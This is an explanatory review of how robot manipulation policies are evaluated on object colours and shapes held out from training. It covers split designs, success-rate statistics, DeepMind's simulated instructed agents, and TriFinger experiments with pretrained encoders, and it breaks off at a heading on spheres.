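# Robot manipulation policies tested on object shapes and colours held out from training

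## What a held-out shape and colour test is

In robot manipulation, a robot arm or hand grasps, moves and places objects. In much current research, a *policy* controls the robot. This is a learned function that takes the robot's observations, usually a camera image and sometimes a written instruction, and returns the next action. In a held-out shape and colour test, researchers train a policy on objects with some shapes and colours, then count how often it succeeds with shapes and colours that were left out of training. The results help indicate whether a robot can handle an unfamiliar mug, for example, and which features of an object the policy relies on.

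### Rewards, demonstrations and encoders

Training needs a measure of how well the policy is doing, and Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, distinguishes two sources for it. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the source is a reward, a number given for the robot's own attempts. In the pick-and-place experiment in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), the policy receives 0.1 for grasping the correct object and holding on to it, and 1.0 for placing it successfully. The reward does not specify which movements to make, so the policy tries actions, and the training algorithm raises the probability of those that led to more reward.

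In *imitation learning*, a person or a planning program demonstrates the task, and the policy is trained to match the recorded actions. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats each recorded situation as an input and the demonstrated action as the correct output. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) identifies its main weakness as small errors that accumulate and carry the robot into unfamiliar states. Researchers usually call imitation learning supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when they use it to adapt a large pretrained model.

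A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels holds 921,600 numbers. The policy's *encoder* compresses them into a much shorter list, which the rest of the policy uses to work out an action. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) used a small encoder with three convolutional layers (banks of filters that slide over the image and respond to local patterns) and joined its output to an encoding of the instruction. An encoder like this learns what to keep along with the rest of the policy, rather than being programmed to keep colour or shape. It therefore tends to keep whatever helped on the training objects, and it may lose a difference that never mattered there. Testing the policy on held-out objects is a way to detect such a loss from behaviour alone.

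### Training contexts and test contexts

Robot tasks run in *episodes*, each a single attempt from a fresh start. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a whole family of such tasks as a *contextual Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, a transition rule $T$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward. The contextual version adds a context $c$, which settles which variant of the task the robot faces. Here

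$$c = (\text{colour}, \text{shape}).$$

The context can change between episodes but never during one:

$$T\big((s',c') \mid (s,c),\,a\big) = 0 \quad \text{whenever } c' \neq c .$$

A red cube, in other words, stays a red cube until the attempt is over.

The experimenter picks a set of training contexts $C_{\text{train}}$ and a set of test contexts $C_{\text{test}}$. $R(\pi, C)$ is the average total reward per episode that policy $\pi$ earns over the contexts in $C$. If the total reward is 1 for a successful episode and 0 for a failed one, this is the success rate. The experimenter may train the policy on $C_{\text{train}}$ up to some limit, and the aim is a high $R(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$. The test is *zero-shot*, meaning that the policy gets no further training on the test objects.

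The policy usually receives pixels rather than $c$ itself, and has to recover colour and shape from them as far as the task requires. Different contexts can affect different parts of the task. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) uses the same framework with contexts such as gravity and friction, which change how objects move but not the reward rule. In a task with instructions, colour instead affects the reward. A red ball and a blue ball roll identically, but the instruction determines which one earns the reward. With two objects on the table, $c$ must also include the second object and the instruction.

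### Three ways to keep objects back

Take four colours and four shapes, so sixteen objects. A *held-out combination* is a pairing that never occurs in training although both of its parts do. Hill and colleagues split the colours into two groups and the shapes into two groups, then train on every pairing except those between one colour group and one shape group. On the grid this removes a block:

| | cube | ball | cylinder | cone |
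|---|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | train | train | train | train |
| **blue** | train | train | train | train |
| **green** | train | train | test | test |
| **yellow** | train | train | test | test |

The training set includes green cubes and balls, and red and blue cylinders, but no green cylinders. To pick out a green cylinder when instructed, the policy must combine what it learned about green from the cubes and balls with what it learned about cylinders from the red and blue ones. A policy that stored each training object as a separate item, with nothing in common between the green ones, would have little basis for choosing correctly. This split therefore tests whether the policy can use colour and shape separately.

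A *held-out value* is a colour or a shape that never occurs in training at all. Suppose training covers only the nine objects in the upper left corner of the grid. The remaining seven then differ in what is new about them:

| | cube | ball | cylinder | cone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | train | train | train | new shape |
| **blue** | train | train | train | new shape |
| **green** | train | train | train | new shape |
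| **yellow** | new colour | new colour | new colour | both new |

The yellow cube, ball and cylinder test whether learned behaviour carries over to an unfamiliar colour. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a block-stacking agent that copes with blocks of new colours because colour makes no difference to the physics. The red, blue and green cones test whether a grasp carries over to a new shape. The yellow cone is closest to ordinary life, where a new object is rarely new in just one respect, but its result is the hardest to interpret. If the robot drops it, the cause could be the colour, the shape or the two together. Results for the six objects that are new in only one respect help to narrow this down. If the robot already fails on red cones, for example, its failure on the yellow cone needs no separate explanation.

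New colours add a difficulty when the instruction names them. A policy trained from scratch without the word "yellow" cannot learn what it means. A pretrained model may well know the word, but its pretraining could also have included yellow cones, so a yellow cone is "unseen" only in the sense that it was absent from the robot training.

Kirk and colleagues rank these tests from easiest to hardest. They call a factor *cardinal* if its values have no natural order, as with a list of shapes. New combinations of familiar cardinal values come fairly early in the ranking, and entirely new cardinal values come last. They see no reason to expect standard RL to succeed on entirely new values without added prior knowledge, such as transfer from related tasks. Colour is a borderline case. As a list of names it has no order, but a camera records it as three intensities, and orange lies between red and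 yellow. Holding out orange may therefore require much less generalisation than holding out blue, although both would be listed in a results table as "unseen colour".

### Two ways to state the loss

Test conditions that come from the same range as training are *in-distribution*, and those from outside it are *out-of-distribution* (OOD). The *generalisation gap* is the difference between the two scores:

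$$\text{gap} = R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\text{test}}).$$

With success rates it comes out in percentage points (pp). *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* reports a *relative drop* instead,

$$P = \frac{\text{OOD} - \text{in-distribution}}{\text{in-distribution}},$$

which is negative when performance falls. Three invented policies show how far the two measures can part:

| policy | training objects | held-out objects | gap | relative drop |
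|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong | 90% | 60% | 30 pp | −33% |
| weak | 45% | 30% | 15 pp | −33% |
| coin-flip | 50% | 50% | 0 pp | 0% |

The weak policy's gap is half the strong policy's, their relative drops are equal, and the coin-flip policy does better than both on either measure. Yet the strong policy would be the best choice for a robot that has to pick up new objects. Kirk and colleagues also criticise the gap because a random policy is likely to have a gap of zero, and they recommend test performance as the main figure, with the gap as a supplement.

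The gap can also reflect differences in how hard the objects are to handle, which matters for shapes. If the held-out shapes happen to be easier to hold than the training shapes, a policy could generalise badly and still show no gap. Repeating the experiment with the training and test sets swapped would separate the effect of difficulty from that of familiarity, but it requires a second training run.

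### Colour picks the target, shape also changes the grasp

Changes of colour and shape affect a robot differently, although the grid treats them as the same kind of axis. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) classifies changes to a task by their effect on the image, the instruction and the behaviour an expert would need. A new object colour alters only the image, while a new size or shape also alters the required behaviour, because the fingers have to close somewhere else. If the instruction names the colour, a new colour alters both the image and the instruction, and the taxonomy gives that case its own axis.

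Their measurements suggest that the distinction matters. They tested three vision-language-action models (VLAs), large pretrained models that map images and an instruction to robot actions, on 4 base tasks and 55 altered versions, with five trials per model and condition. Purely visual changes, except to camera viewpoint, generally reduced performance less than changes that required new behaviour. Adding a much larger and more varied set of robot data helped one of the models in several areas, but not significantly on altered object sizes and shapes. These policies learned by imitation, so the results only hint at what RL produces, and five trials per condition is very few.

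Simulation can weaken the asymmetry between shape and colour. Hill and colleagues point out that in their simulated room, lifting an object doesn't depend on its shape, only to some degree on its extent. A held-out shape there mostly tests recognition, so the results are weak evidence of whether a real robot could grasp an unfamiliar shape such as a cone.

A task with a single object on the table cannot show whether a policy combines colour and shape. If a policy trained on red cylinders and green cubes is given only a green cylinder, it can ignore colour and grasp the object as it would any other cylinder, even though the combination was held out from training. To test the combination, the task needs a second object, called a *distractor*, and an instruction that identifies the target only by its colour and shape together.

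Even a test with several objects and a colour word in the instruction may not show whether a policy uses that word. *ManipScope* (2026), a diagnostic benchmark, tested six published policies trained on simulated tasks with a red, a green and a blue block, but replaced the usual instruction with "Pick up the blue block." Five of the six never moved the blue block first in 100 runs. They moved the red one first in 99, and four of the five still completed the original block-ordering task in most of those runs. Their good scores on the original task therefore depended little on the colour word. *ManipScope* was not designed to compare RL with imitation, but either can produce a policy that follows a fixed routine. Such a routine is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right action in training but not in general.

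### The 75% floor

Hill and colleagues build their colour-shape task so that a policy needs both the colour word and the shape word. The room holds two objects. In some trials the distractor matches the target's colour, and in others it matches the target's shape, so a policy that ignored one of the words would have to guess in some trials.

Suppose the distractor shares the target's shape in half the trials and its colour in the other half, and suppose the policy uses only shape. Told to fetch a green cylinder, it faces a green cube in some trials and picks correctly every time. In the others it faces a red cylinder, has no basis for choosing, and is right half the time. Its score is

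$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = 75\%.$$

A policy that uses only colour also succeeds 75% of the time on this task. A 75% success rate is therefore no evidence that a policy combines the colour and shape words, even though blind guessing gives only 50%.

The floor depends on the choice of distractors. If a fraction $q$ of them share the target's shape, the shape-only policy scores $1 - q/2$. When the distractor is drawn at random from the other fifteen objects in the grid, only three share the target's shape, so $q = 0.2$ and the floor rises to 90%. Choosing distractors at random therefore makes the test much easier to pass on shape alone, even though it looks fairer.

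These scores assume that the robot never fails a grasp. If it completes only 90% of its attempts on the right object, the shape-only policy scores 67.5% and a policy that combines the words perfectly scores 90%. The best remedy is to report trials where the distractor has a different shape separately from trials where it has the same shape. With perfect grasping, the shape-only policy scores 100% when the shapes differ and 50% when they match, a difference the 75% average doesn't show.

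### How many trials, and how many objects

Success rates come from a finite number of attempts, and for robots the number is often small. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of 113 methods for multi-fingered hands, finds that where papers state how many real-robot trials lie behind a single reported rate, the commonest answer is ten. The survey recommends the Wilson interval for the uncertainty. With $s$ successes and $f$ failures among $n$ trials, it covers the range

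$$\frac{s + z^2/2}{n + z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{n + z^2}\sqrt{\frac{s f}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Eight successes in ten trials give

$$\frac{8 + 1.92}{13.84} \;\pm\; \frac{1.96}{13.84}\sqrt{1.6 + 0.96} = 0.717 \pm 0.227,$$

or about 49% to 94%. The same 80% from 160 successes in 200 trials gives about 74% to 85%.

Ten trials are too few to distinguish a score of 80% from 75%, or from the 50% expected from guessing. Two hundred trials rule out guessing, but 75% is still just inside the interval, so an 80% score on the two-object task could still come from a policy that ignores colour.

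The gap between two success rates is more uncertain than either rate, since both contribute error. A policy that succeeds in 9 of 10 trials on training objects and 6 of 10 on held-out ones shows a gap of 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly ±36 points by the normal approximation. With 200 trials on each side, the margin shrinks to about ±8 points. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that distinguishing a 60% policy from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, at the conventional 5% significance and 80% power. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark that runs ten episodes per task, treats its own single-task figures as coarse indicators and advises at least 100 episodes for drawing conclusions about one task.

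Running more trials does not make up for testing too few objects. Two hundred attempts at yellow objects give a precise success rate for yellow but leave the rate for the next new colour as uncertain as before. Abuelsamen argues that the number of objects is the count that matters for claims about unseen objects. The survey's proposed protocol uses 20 objects at five trials each as a first screen, and 93 objects for a claim accurate to within ten percentage points. Of the 40 papers that state how many unseen objects they used, half used ten or fewer. A 4×4 grid with one colour held out has a sample of one unseen colour, however many trials are run. These intervals also do not cover variation between training runs. The same recipe can produce policies that behave differently when trained with different random seeds.

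### Should the test get harder instead?

Some researchers doubt that new objects are the right thing to test. In *Inductive Generalization for Robotic Manipulation*, Macaluso, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual shifts (lighting, clutter, diverse objects) have no structure, and that policies can pass by interpolating within their training distributions. They propose testing *inductive generalisation*, using variants of a task that get progressively harder beyond the training range. The idea comes from work on language models, where tests of longer sequences and counting exposed limits that other tests had missed. They report that policies that appear to withstand the usual shifts fail this test.

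Other recent benchmarks, all outside RL, lend the complaint some support. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) trained policies on demonstrations that included shaking a pepper pot once and three times, then asked for two shakes. No policy generalised well to unseen counts, and some kept shaking and never put the pot down. Pretrained models did better with new colours and shapes, although no policy scored above 20% on one placing task, stacking one block on another. Under the ranking of Kirk and colleagues, two shakes should have been easy, because two lies between one and three, and new colours should have been hard. Pretraining on large image collections probably explains part of the reversal, since it exposes models to many colours and shapes but gives them no practice at counting their own actions.

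*StellaVLA* (2026) reports a similar result on a benchmark with three difficulty levels, where training uses only the easiest. Its policy, which also receives one demonstration of the target task at test time, scored 80% on unseen objects at every level. On long-horizon tasks, every method compared fell to near zero at the two harder levels.

A policy can do well on unfamiliar objects and still be unable to extend a procedure by a step or two, and Macaluso and colleagues are right that a held-out object test won't reveal this. But their proposal doesn't replace the grid for finding out which features a policy uses. A progressively harder test needs an order of difficulty, which colours essentially lack and shapes have only along particular dimensions such as length or width. When a policy fails a longer task, it is also unclear whether it confused the objects or lost track of the steps.

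The order of difficulty levels also needs checking. *RoboSPA* (2026) grades its tasks into five levels. Between the easiest and hardest levels, success at stacking blocks in a given colour order fell from 91% to 1% for one policy and from 99% to 18% for another. But when the first policy had to pick mugs by distance, its success rates across the five levels were 39%, 51%, 52%, 49% and 38%, with no steady decline.

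## Instructed agents tested on colour and shape pairs they never met

The held-out combination test grew out of a dispute about the human mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn compared neural networks with theories that the mind works on symbols, much as a computer program does. They challenged defenders of neural networks to explain why people who can think one thought can also think others with related content, a property they called *systematicity*. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", even on hearing it for the first time. A network that merely implemented a symbol system would not count as an answer. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) listed several networks that supposedly met the challenge, and judged that it was generally unclear whether they did.

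Researchers can measure part of the question by giving a policy instructions. If a policy that fetches green cubes and red cylinders on request is systematic, it should also fetch a green cylinder. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran a series of such tests between 2017 and 2020, all in simulation, on *agents*, meaning policies that control a simulated body.

### The 2017 agent

In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017) put an agent with a first-person view in a room with two objects and gave it a one- or two-word instruction, such as "blue ladder". The agent earned a positive reward for walking up to the right object and a negative one for choosing the wrong one.

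In a first experiment with 59 single words, an agent trained by RL on this reward alone learned nothing over millions of episodes. Hermann and colleagues therefore added prediction tasks, which give the network something to learn from at every step. The network had to predict the next camera image from the current image and the chosen action, and it had to predict the instruction word from the image. Two more tasks concerned reward. All these tasks shaped the encoder along with the original reward, and word prediction in particular pushed it to keep information about what the colour and shape words refer to.

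The vocabulary for the colour-shape test had 13 colours and 40 shapes, which makes 520 pairs. The agent trained on about 90% of them and was tested on the rest. In one version, training also included single words, so the agent met "blue" and "ladder" separately. In the other, it met only pairs and had to work out which word in "blue ladder" referred to the colour. It handled the held-out pairs in both versions, and needed fewer training episodes in the pairs-only version. Hermann and colleagues suggest that this is because a pair carries more information per episode than a single word.

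They also used a held-out pair as the distractor in each test episode, because an agent could choose the unfamiliar object by elimination if the distractor were familiar. Held-out pairs never appeared in training, even as distractors.

Hermann and colleagues present this result as learning curves, averaged over the best five of sixteen hyperparameter settings. They state no success rates to compare with the 75% that a policy using only one feature can reach. The size of the split is uncertain. A caption gives the 90% figure, but the method description excludes every pair containing any of five shapes or four colours, which would leave only 35 × 9 = 315 pairs for training, about 61%. Under that rule, the agent in the pairs-only version would never have encountered the word "red". Since it did well in that version, the caption is probably closer to what they ran.

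Two smaller experiments came closer to testing held-out values. After learning "larger" and "smaller" on ten shapes, the agent applied the words to five new shapes with almost perfect accuracy. After learning "lighter" and "darker" on seven colours, it did better than chance on four new ones but made clear mistakes. Hermann and colleagues suspect that seven colours were too few for the agent to learn how lightness depends on red, green and blue intensities.

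### Ninety-six pairs in training, four in the test

Two years later, Hill and colleagues investigated the conditions under which such agents generalise. They kept the agent simple. A small recurrent network processes the instruction word by word. A second recurrent network serves as memory and receives the combined image and instruction signal at every time step. The agent uses the state of this memory to compute a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward.

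The training algorithm is an *actor-critic* method. Many copies of the agent act in parallel and send records of their experience to a central learner. The learner raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than the agent had estimated, and lowers it for those that led to less. The copies use a slightly older policy than the learner's, so the learner reweights their records to correct for the difference.

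In the colour-shape task, the agent again faced two objects and had to move to the one named in an instruction such as "find a red ball". The split left out one corner of a ten-by-ten grid:

| | tv, ball, balloon, cake, can, cassette, chair, guitar | hat, ice lolly |
|---|---|---|
| **black, magenta, blue, cyan, yellow, grey, pink, orange** | 64 pairs, train | 16 pairs, train |
| **red, green** | 16 pairs, train | 4 pairs, test |

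Before the agent encountered a red hat, it had seen red on eight other shapes and hats in eight other colours. That is generous coverage, and the whole test used only two colours and two shapes.

Hill and colleagues trained five agents in a 3D room and five in a 2D grid world seen from above, with simple figures such as circles and triangles in place of the 3D objects. On the held-out pairs, the 3D agents averaged 97% and the grid agents 91%. With so few agents, the difference was not significant (p = 0.20). Its 95% interval works out to roughly −4 to +16 percentage points, so the results are compatible with either no advantage for 3D or a large one.

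Both averages are well above the 75% floor. The even mix of distractors behind that floor also yields a worst case for each feature. If an agent with overall accuracy $a$ made all its mistakes in trials that only colour could settle, its accuracy in those trials would be

$$x = 2a - 1,$$

which is 94% for the 3D agents and 82% for the grid agents. The calculation is the same for shape. On average, then, the agents in both worlds must have used both words most of the time.

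### A moving camera and a still image

The colour-shape task can also be treated as an ordinary image classification problem. Hill and colleagues trained a classifier to answer "left" or "right" from the first frame of each episode. The classifier had the same architecture as the agent up to the final layer. It reached 95% on the training instructions but only 80% on the held-out pairs. The agent, which could walk around and look again, scored 100% on both.

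By the formula above, the classifier could have scored 80% with only 60% accuracy, not far from guessing, in trials that depend on one of the two features. Hill and colleagues conclude that seeing an object from many positions teaches the agent more about its colour and shape, much as adding altered copies of images helps an image classifier.

This reading is plausible, but the agent and the classifier differed in several ways. The agent learned from reward and the classifier from correct answers. The agent also walked right up to the objects, while the classifier judged them from across the room, and Hill and colleagues offer distance as a reason for the classifier's lower training score. The experiment therefore can't establish that RL generalises better than supervised learning. A classifier trained on frames from the agent's walks would have been a closer comparison.

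### Lifting and putting

Hill and colleagues also held out pairings of a verb with an object, in a different simulated room with 26 possible actions. The agent learned to find 43 kinds of object but to lift only 31 of them. It was then tested on lifting the other twelve, which included a helicopter, a vase and a bus. A lift counted once the object had been more than half a metre up for two seconds, and the agent succeeded almost every time. In a second version, it practised lifting every kind of object, but the instructions named only colours ("lift a green object"). It then had to lift the twelve by the names of their shapes, and again succeeded almost every time.

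These scores are weaker evidence about robot manipulation than they seem because, as the paper acknowledges, lifting in this simulator hardly depends on shape. A white box appears around any object within reach, and the agent grips with a single grab command, so it never has to decide where fingers should close. The agent carried over to the helicopter the link between the word "lift" and a routine that works on nearly everything.

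Placing an object depends somewhat more on its shape, since a held object can catch on an obstacle such as the head of the bed. Here the agent practised lifting all the objects, but practised putting only about twenty kinds of them on a bed or a tray. It then had to place ten other kinds, which it had only lifted before, and succeeded more than 90% of the time. Guessing would succeed about one time in six, since the room held three small objects and two places to put them.

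To compare this with the grid world, Hill and colleagues cut the task to ten objects and one destination, the bed. Only three objects were available for practice in putting, and the other seven formed the test:

| version of the ten-object task | training objects | held-out objects |
|---|---|---|
| grid world, fixed view from above | 99% | 40% |
| grid world, view centred on the agent | 93% | 60% |
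| 3D room | 99% | 63% |

The 3D agents beat the fixed-view grid agents by 23 percentage points, and this time the difference was significant. But the 3D agents scored far below the 90% reached in the full version. The most likely reason is that they practised with three objects instead of about twenty, though the two versions differ in other ways too.

### Why the viewpoint matters

The middle row of the table accounts for most of the difference between the two worlds. In the fixed view, the agent is a small square that can be in any of 81 places, and the image that goes with "walk to the object on your left" is different for each one. When the view is centred on the agent, as in an *egocentric* (first-person) camera, an object two squares to the left always appears at the same point in the image, so what the agent learns in one corner of the room applies in the others. The centred view made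 the held-out task easier, although it made the training task harder to learn.

Another possible explanation was that having to use memory made the agent more robust. The centred view covered only five by five squares, so the agent often couldn't see the bed and had to remember where it was. Hill and colleagues tested this explanation with a centred view large enough to show the whole room at all times. The agents scored 64% on held-out objects, about the same as with the small window, so the partial view was not the cause.

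In the fixed view, a carried object hides the agent, so the agent may lose track of its own position. Making the agent visible behind its load did not help, as the held-out score was 38%, compared with 42% when the agent was hidden.

A camera on a robot's wrist keeps the gripper at a fixed place in the image, unlike a camera on the wall. The grid-world experiment therefore gives a reason to expect better generalisation from the wrist camera, though the experiment involved no gripper and no real images.

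### Six words or a hundred

The same agent failed badly at negation. Hill and colleagues trained it on instructions such as "find a box" for every object, but on negated instructions such as "find a not box" for only some of them. In negated trials, the room held the named object and one other, and the agent was rewarded for finding the other one. They then tested it on negated instructions for eight objects that had never been paired with "not" in training.

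With six negated words in training, the agent scored 100% on those six and 40% on the held-out ones. Guessing would give 50%, so on held-out words the agent went to the object it should have avoided more often than to the correct one. The held-out score rose to 60% with 40 training words and 78% with 100. Training accuracy fell to 91% over the same range because the training task became harder, which accounts for part of the drop in the generalisation gap from 60 percentage points to 13.

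Hill and colleagues suspect that the agent with six words learned each negated instruction as a name for a set, so that "not box" meant the other five objects. A new word after "not" would have no such set, leaving the agent with only the word's plain meaning, which would explain a score below chance. With a hundred words, learning one rule for "not" is simpler than learning a hundred separate sets.

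Later work suggests that the number of training instructions needed depends on the encoder. In *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020) trained agents in grid worlds on instructions such as "get something different from mud". Six training instructions were enough for the agents to extend negation to new objects, provided that the width of each convolutional filter and the step by which it moved both evenly divided the width of a grid square in pixels. When the instruction was part of the image, the encoder's output also had to have exactly one cell per grid square. Agents whose encoders did not meet these conditions learned the training instructions just as well but failed on new ones.

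The two experiments differ in that León and colleagues wrote instructions in a formal language and used a separate program to break long ones into steps. Their remedy also has no direct equivalent for camera images, which have no squares to line up with. Still, their encoders were indistinguishable on the training instructions, and only testing on held-out instructions showed which encoders had learned a usable rule.

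### Do the words do the work?

An instruction such as "red ball" names the colour and the shape separately, which may be the only reason the agent generalises to new pairs. Hill and colleagues tested this with a grid-world task that an agent can attempt with or without words. The grid holds four objects of each of two kinds, which differ in either colour or shape but not both. One kind earns a reward, and touching the other ends the episode. One agent was given the name of the rewarded kind. The other had to try an object and continue with that kind if it earned a reward.

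Training covered half of the colour-shape combinations and the test covered the other half, a much harsher split than holding out four pairs in a hundred. To keep the comparison fair, the results include only episodes in which the first choice was correct. The agent without words did worse than the agent with words on both the held-out and training combinations, by similar amounts, and the gap shrank with further training. Both agents were well above chance on the held-out half. Words may speed up learning, but an agent can evidently treat colour and shape as separate properties without them.

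### How long the test pairs take

A final success rate does not show when an agent learned to generalise. Lin, Azaman and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Reinforcement*, measured this in navigating agents that had to find one of four objects. They used five colours and five shapes and held out the diagonal of the grid, so each colour appeared in training with four of the five shapes, and each shape with four of the five colours. On average, three agents needed about 67,000 episodes of training to master the 20 training pairs and about 95,000 to reach the same standard on the five held-out pairs. Stopping once the agents had mastered the training pairs would therefore have left a generalisation gap that about 28,000 more episodes closed.

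Lin and colleagues overstate the case somewhat when they describe their agents as learning to decompose the instructions, because the main version received colour and shape in two separate slots. They found that agents which had first learned single colour and shape words needed only about 5,500 further episodes to master the held-out pairs, a speed-up of roughly twenty times. But the single-word stage took 168,000 episodes, so the two stages together took longer than training on pairs from the start.

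Replacing the slots with a text encoder pretrained on images and their captions also let the agent follow instructions naming five colours absent from its own training. The encoder had presumably learned from the captioned images how those colour words relate to the familiar ones, which it could not have learned from reward alone.

### The orange duck

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group, describes a simulated playroom in which pairs of people played more than 600,000 short games, with one person giving an instruction in free-form English and the other carrying it out. The group chose one object at random, the orange duck, and removed the roughly 23,000 episodes that contained one. The data still included other orange objects and ducks of other colours.

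The agent's training was based on imitation. It copied recorded human actions by behavioural cloning. A second network learned to distinguish human behaviour from the agent's, and the agent received an RL reward whenever this network classified its behaviour as human. The group added two auxiliary tasks, one of which used labels from the simulator to train the agent to recognise which coloured objects were in view.

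The agent did almost as well as one trained with orange ducks included, both at lifting an orange duck and at saying what colour it was. During the lifting test, the group always put a duck of another colour in the room, so an agent that ignored colour would often have picked up the wrong one. An equally strict test of the word "duck" would also need an orange object of another kind in the room.

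The result can't be credited to RL in particular. On a simpler task in the same playroom, an agent trained on the learned reward without behavioural cloning learned nothing. On lifting in general, cloning alone reached 13%, adding the auxiliary tasks raised this to 55%, and adding RL raised it to 76%, compared with 93% for people. RL clearly improved the agent, but the group did not repeat the duck test without RL. The auxiliary task with labelled objects also trained the encoder directly on object colours and kinds, which training on task reward alone does not do.

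In a 2021 follow-up, *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, the group introduced an entirely new object, a drum. The agent learned to lift it and name its colour from only a few hours of added human demonstrations, whereas the orange duck had required no further training.

In *ASPECT* (2026), an agent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, had to pick up a yellow toy duck it hadn't seen in training. The room was also new, with brick walls and a wooden floor instead of the grass and concrete used in training. The agent succeeded in 3.2 of 10 attempts on average. Using language to relate the new task to a familiar one raised this to 8.8 without retraining the policy. Because the duck and the room changed together, the plain agent's low score can't be attributed to the duck alone.

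## A robot finger trained on four cube colours and tested on new colours and a sphere

DeepMind's agents learned their encoder and policy together, so a failure on a new colour could come from the encoder producing a misleading summary of the image or from the policy misusing a good one. In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, which appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2022, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) trained the encoder first and then the policy, on different sets of colours. A test colour could then be new to the policy alone or to both. Their task is also closer to real manipulation, because the policy moves the joints of a robot finger instead of issuing a single grab command.

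### The finger and its two tasks

The finger, part of the open-source TriFinger robot platform, has three joints and works in a bowl-shaped stage that holds one object. The policies were trained in an adapted version of CausalWorld, a simulated benchmark built for the same robot, so that they could later run on the real finger.

In the *reaching* task, the finger has two seconds to touch a cube that cannot move. At each time step $t$ the policy receives the reward

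$$r_t = -750\,\big[d(g, e_t) - d(g, e_{t-1})\big],$$

where $e_t$ is the position of the fingertip, $g$ is the position of the cube and $d$ is the distance between them. The policy gains reward for moving closer and loses it for moving away. Over a whole episode of $T$ steps the intermediate distances cancel, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = 750\,\big[d(g, e_0) - d(g, e_T)\big].$$

This formula does not include colour. The policy works with a single object and needs only its position, whereas a policy that has to find a red ball must use colour to choose its target.

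In the *pushing* task, the finger has four seconds to push the cube to a goal position that changes each episode. The reward adds a term for the cube's progress towards the goal and a bonus for overlap with the goal position.

Both tasks' scores allow for partial success. The reaching score is how much closer the finger gets to the cube, as a fraction of the most it could, from 0 if it ends no closer than it started to 1 if it touches the centre of a face. The pushing score is the share of the cube's volume that overlaps with the goal, and the task looks solved at about 80%.

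### Eight colours for the encoder, four for the policy

The encoders learned from a dataset that Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, had built for the same robot. Its million simulated images vary in seven factors: the three joint angles, the cube's position along two axes, its rotation and its colour. The colours come from twelve hues spaced evenly around the colour wheel, of which the encoders saw eight. The policies then trained on four of the eight:

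| hues | approximate colours | encoder | policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210°, 270°, 300°, 330° | azure, violet, magenta, rose | trained | trained |
| 0°, 120°, 150°, 180° | red, green, blue-green, cyan | trained | new |
| 30°, 60°, 90°, 240° | orange, yellow, yellow-green, blue | new | new |

Each encoder is half of a *variational autoencoder*. The encoder turns an image $x$ into a list $z$ of ten numbers, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from the list. Training maximises

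$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term measures how well the decoder rebuilds the image. The second penalises the encoder when its distribution over lists, $q(z\mid x)$, differs from a fixed normal distribution $p(z)$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of that penalty. Neither term depends on the robot's task.

Träuble and colleagues trained 240 encoders, half on single images and half on pairs of images. Training on pairs is a weak form of supervision that encourages an encoder to use separate numbers for separate factors. Each half included one encoder for every combination of three values of $\beta$, two schedules for introducing the penalty, images with or without noise, and ten random seeds.

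They then froze the encoders and trained the policies with *soft actor-critic*, an RL algorithm that favours policies with high reward and varied actions. Each policy received the encoder's ten numbers, the joint angles and velocities, and, for pushing, the goal position. For reaching, they trained 20 policies per encoder, or 4,800 policies. Pushing took about ten times as much computing, so they used only 96 encoders with ten policies each, or 960 policies. They repeated everything with a penalty on the policy's weights, which brought the total to 11,520 policies.

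### OOD1, OOD2 and seven test environments

Dittadi and colleagues had named the two levels of shift. The policy is trained on only some of the colours in the encoder's training images. In *OOD1*, the test images come from the encoder's training set but show colours that are new to the policy. In *OOD2*, the test images are new to both the encoder and the policy.

Träuble and colleagues tested policies in seven environments:

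| environment | object | colours | shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | simulated cube | policy's training colours | none |
| 2 | simulated cube | new to the policy | OOD1 |
| 3 | simulated cube | new to policy and encoder | OOD2 |
| 4 | simulated sphere | policy's training colours | OOD2 |
| 5 | simulated sphere | new to the policy | OOD2 |
| 6 | simulated sphere | new to policy and encoder | OOD2 |
| 7 | objects on the real robot | various | OOD2 |

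Every sphere counts as OOD2, whatever its colour, because the encoder's training images contained only cubes. The real robot also counts as OOD2, because its camera images differ from simulated ones in many ways.

The new colours differ in how far they are from the colours used in training, and an average over four colours doesn't show this. Orange, yellow-green and blue are each one 30° hue step from a colour in the encoder's images, and only yellow is two steps away. Red is one step from rose, which the policies trained on, while green is three steps from the policies' nearest training colour.

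### The sphere

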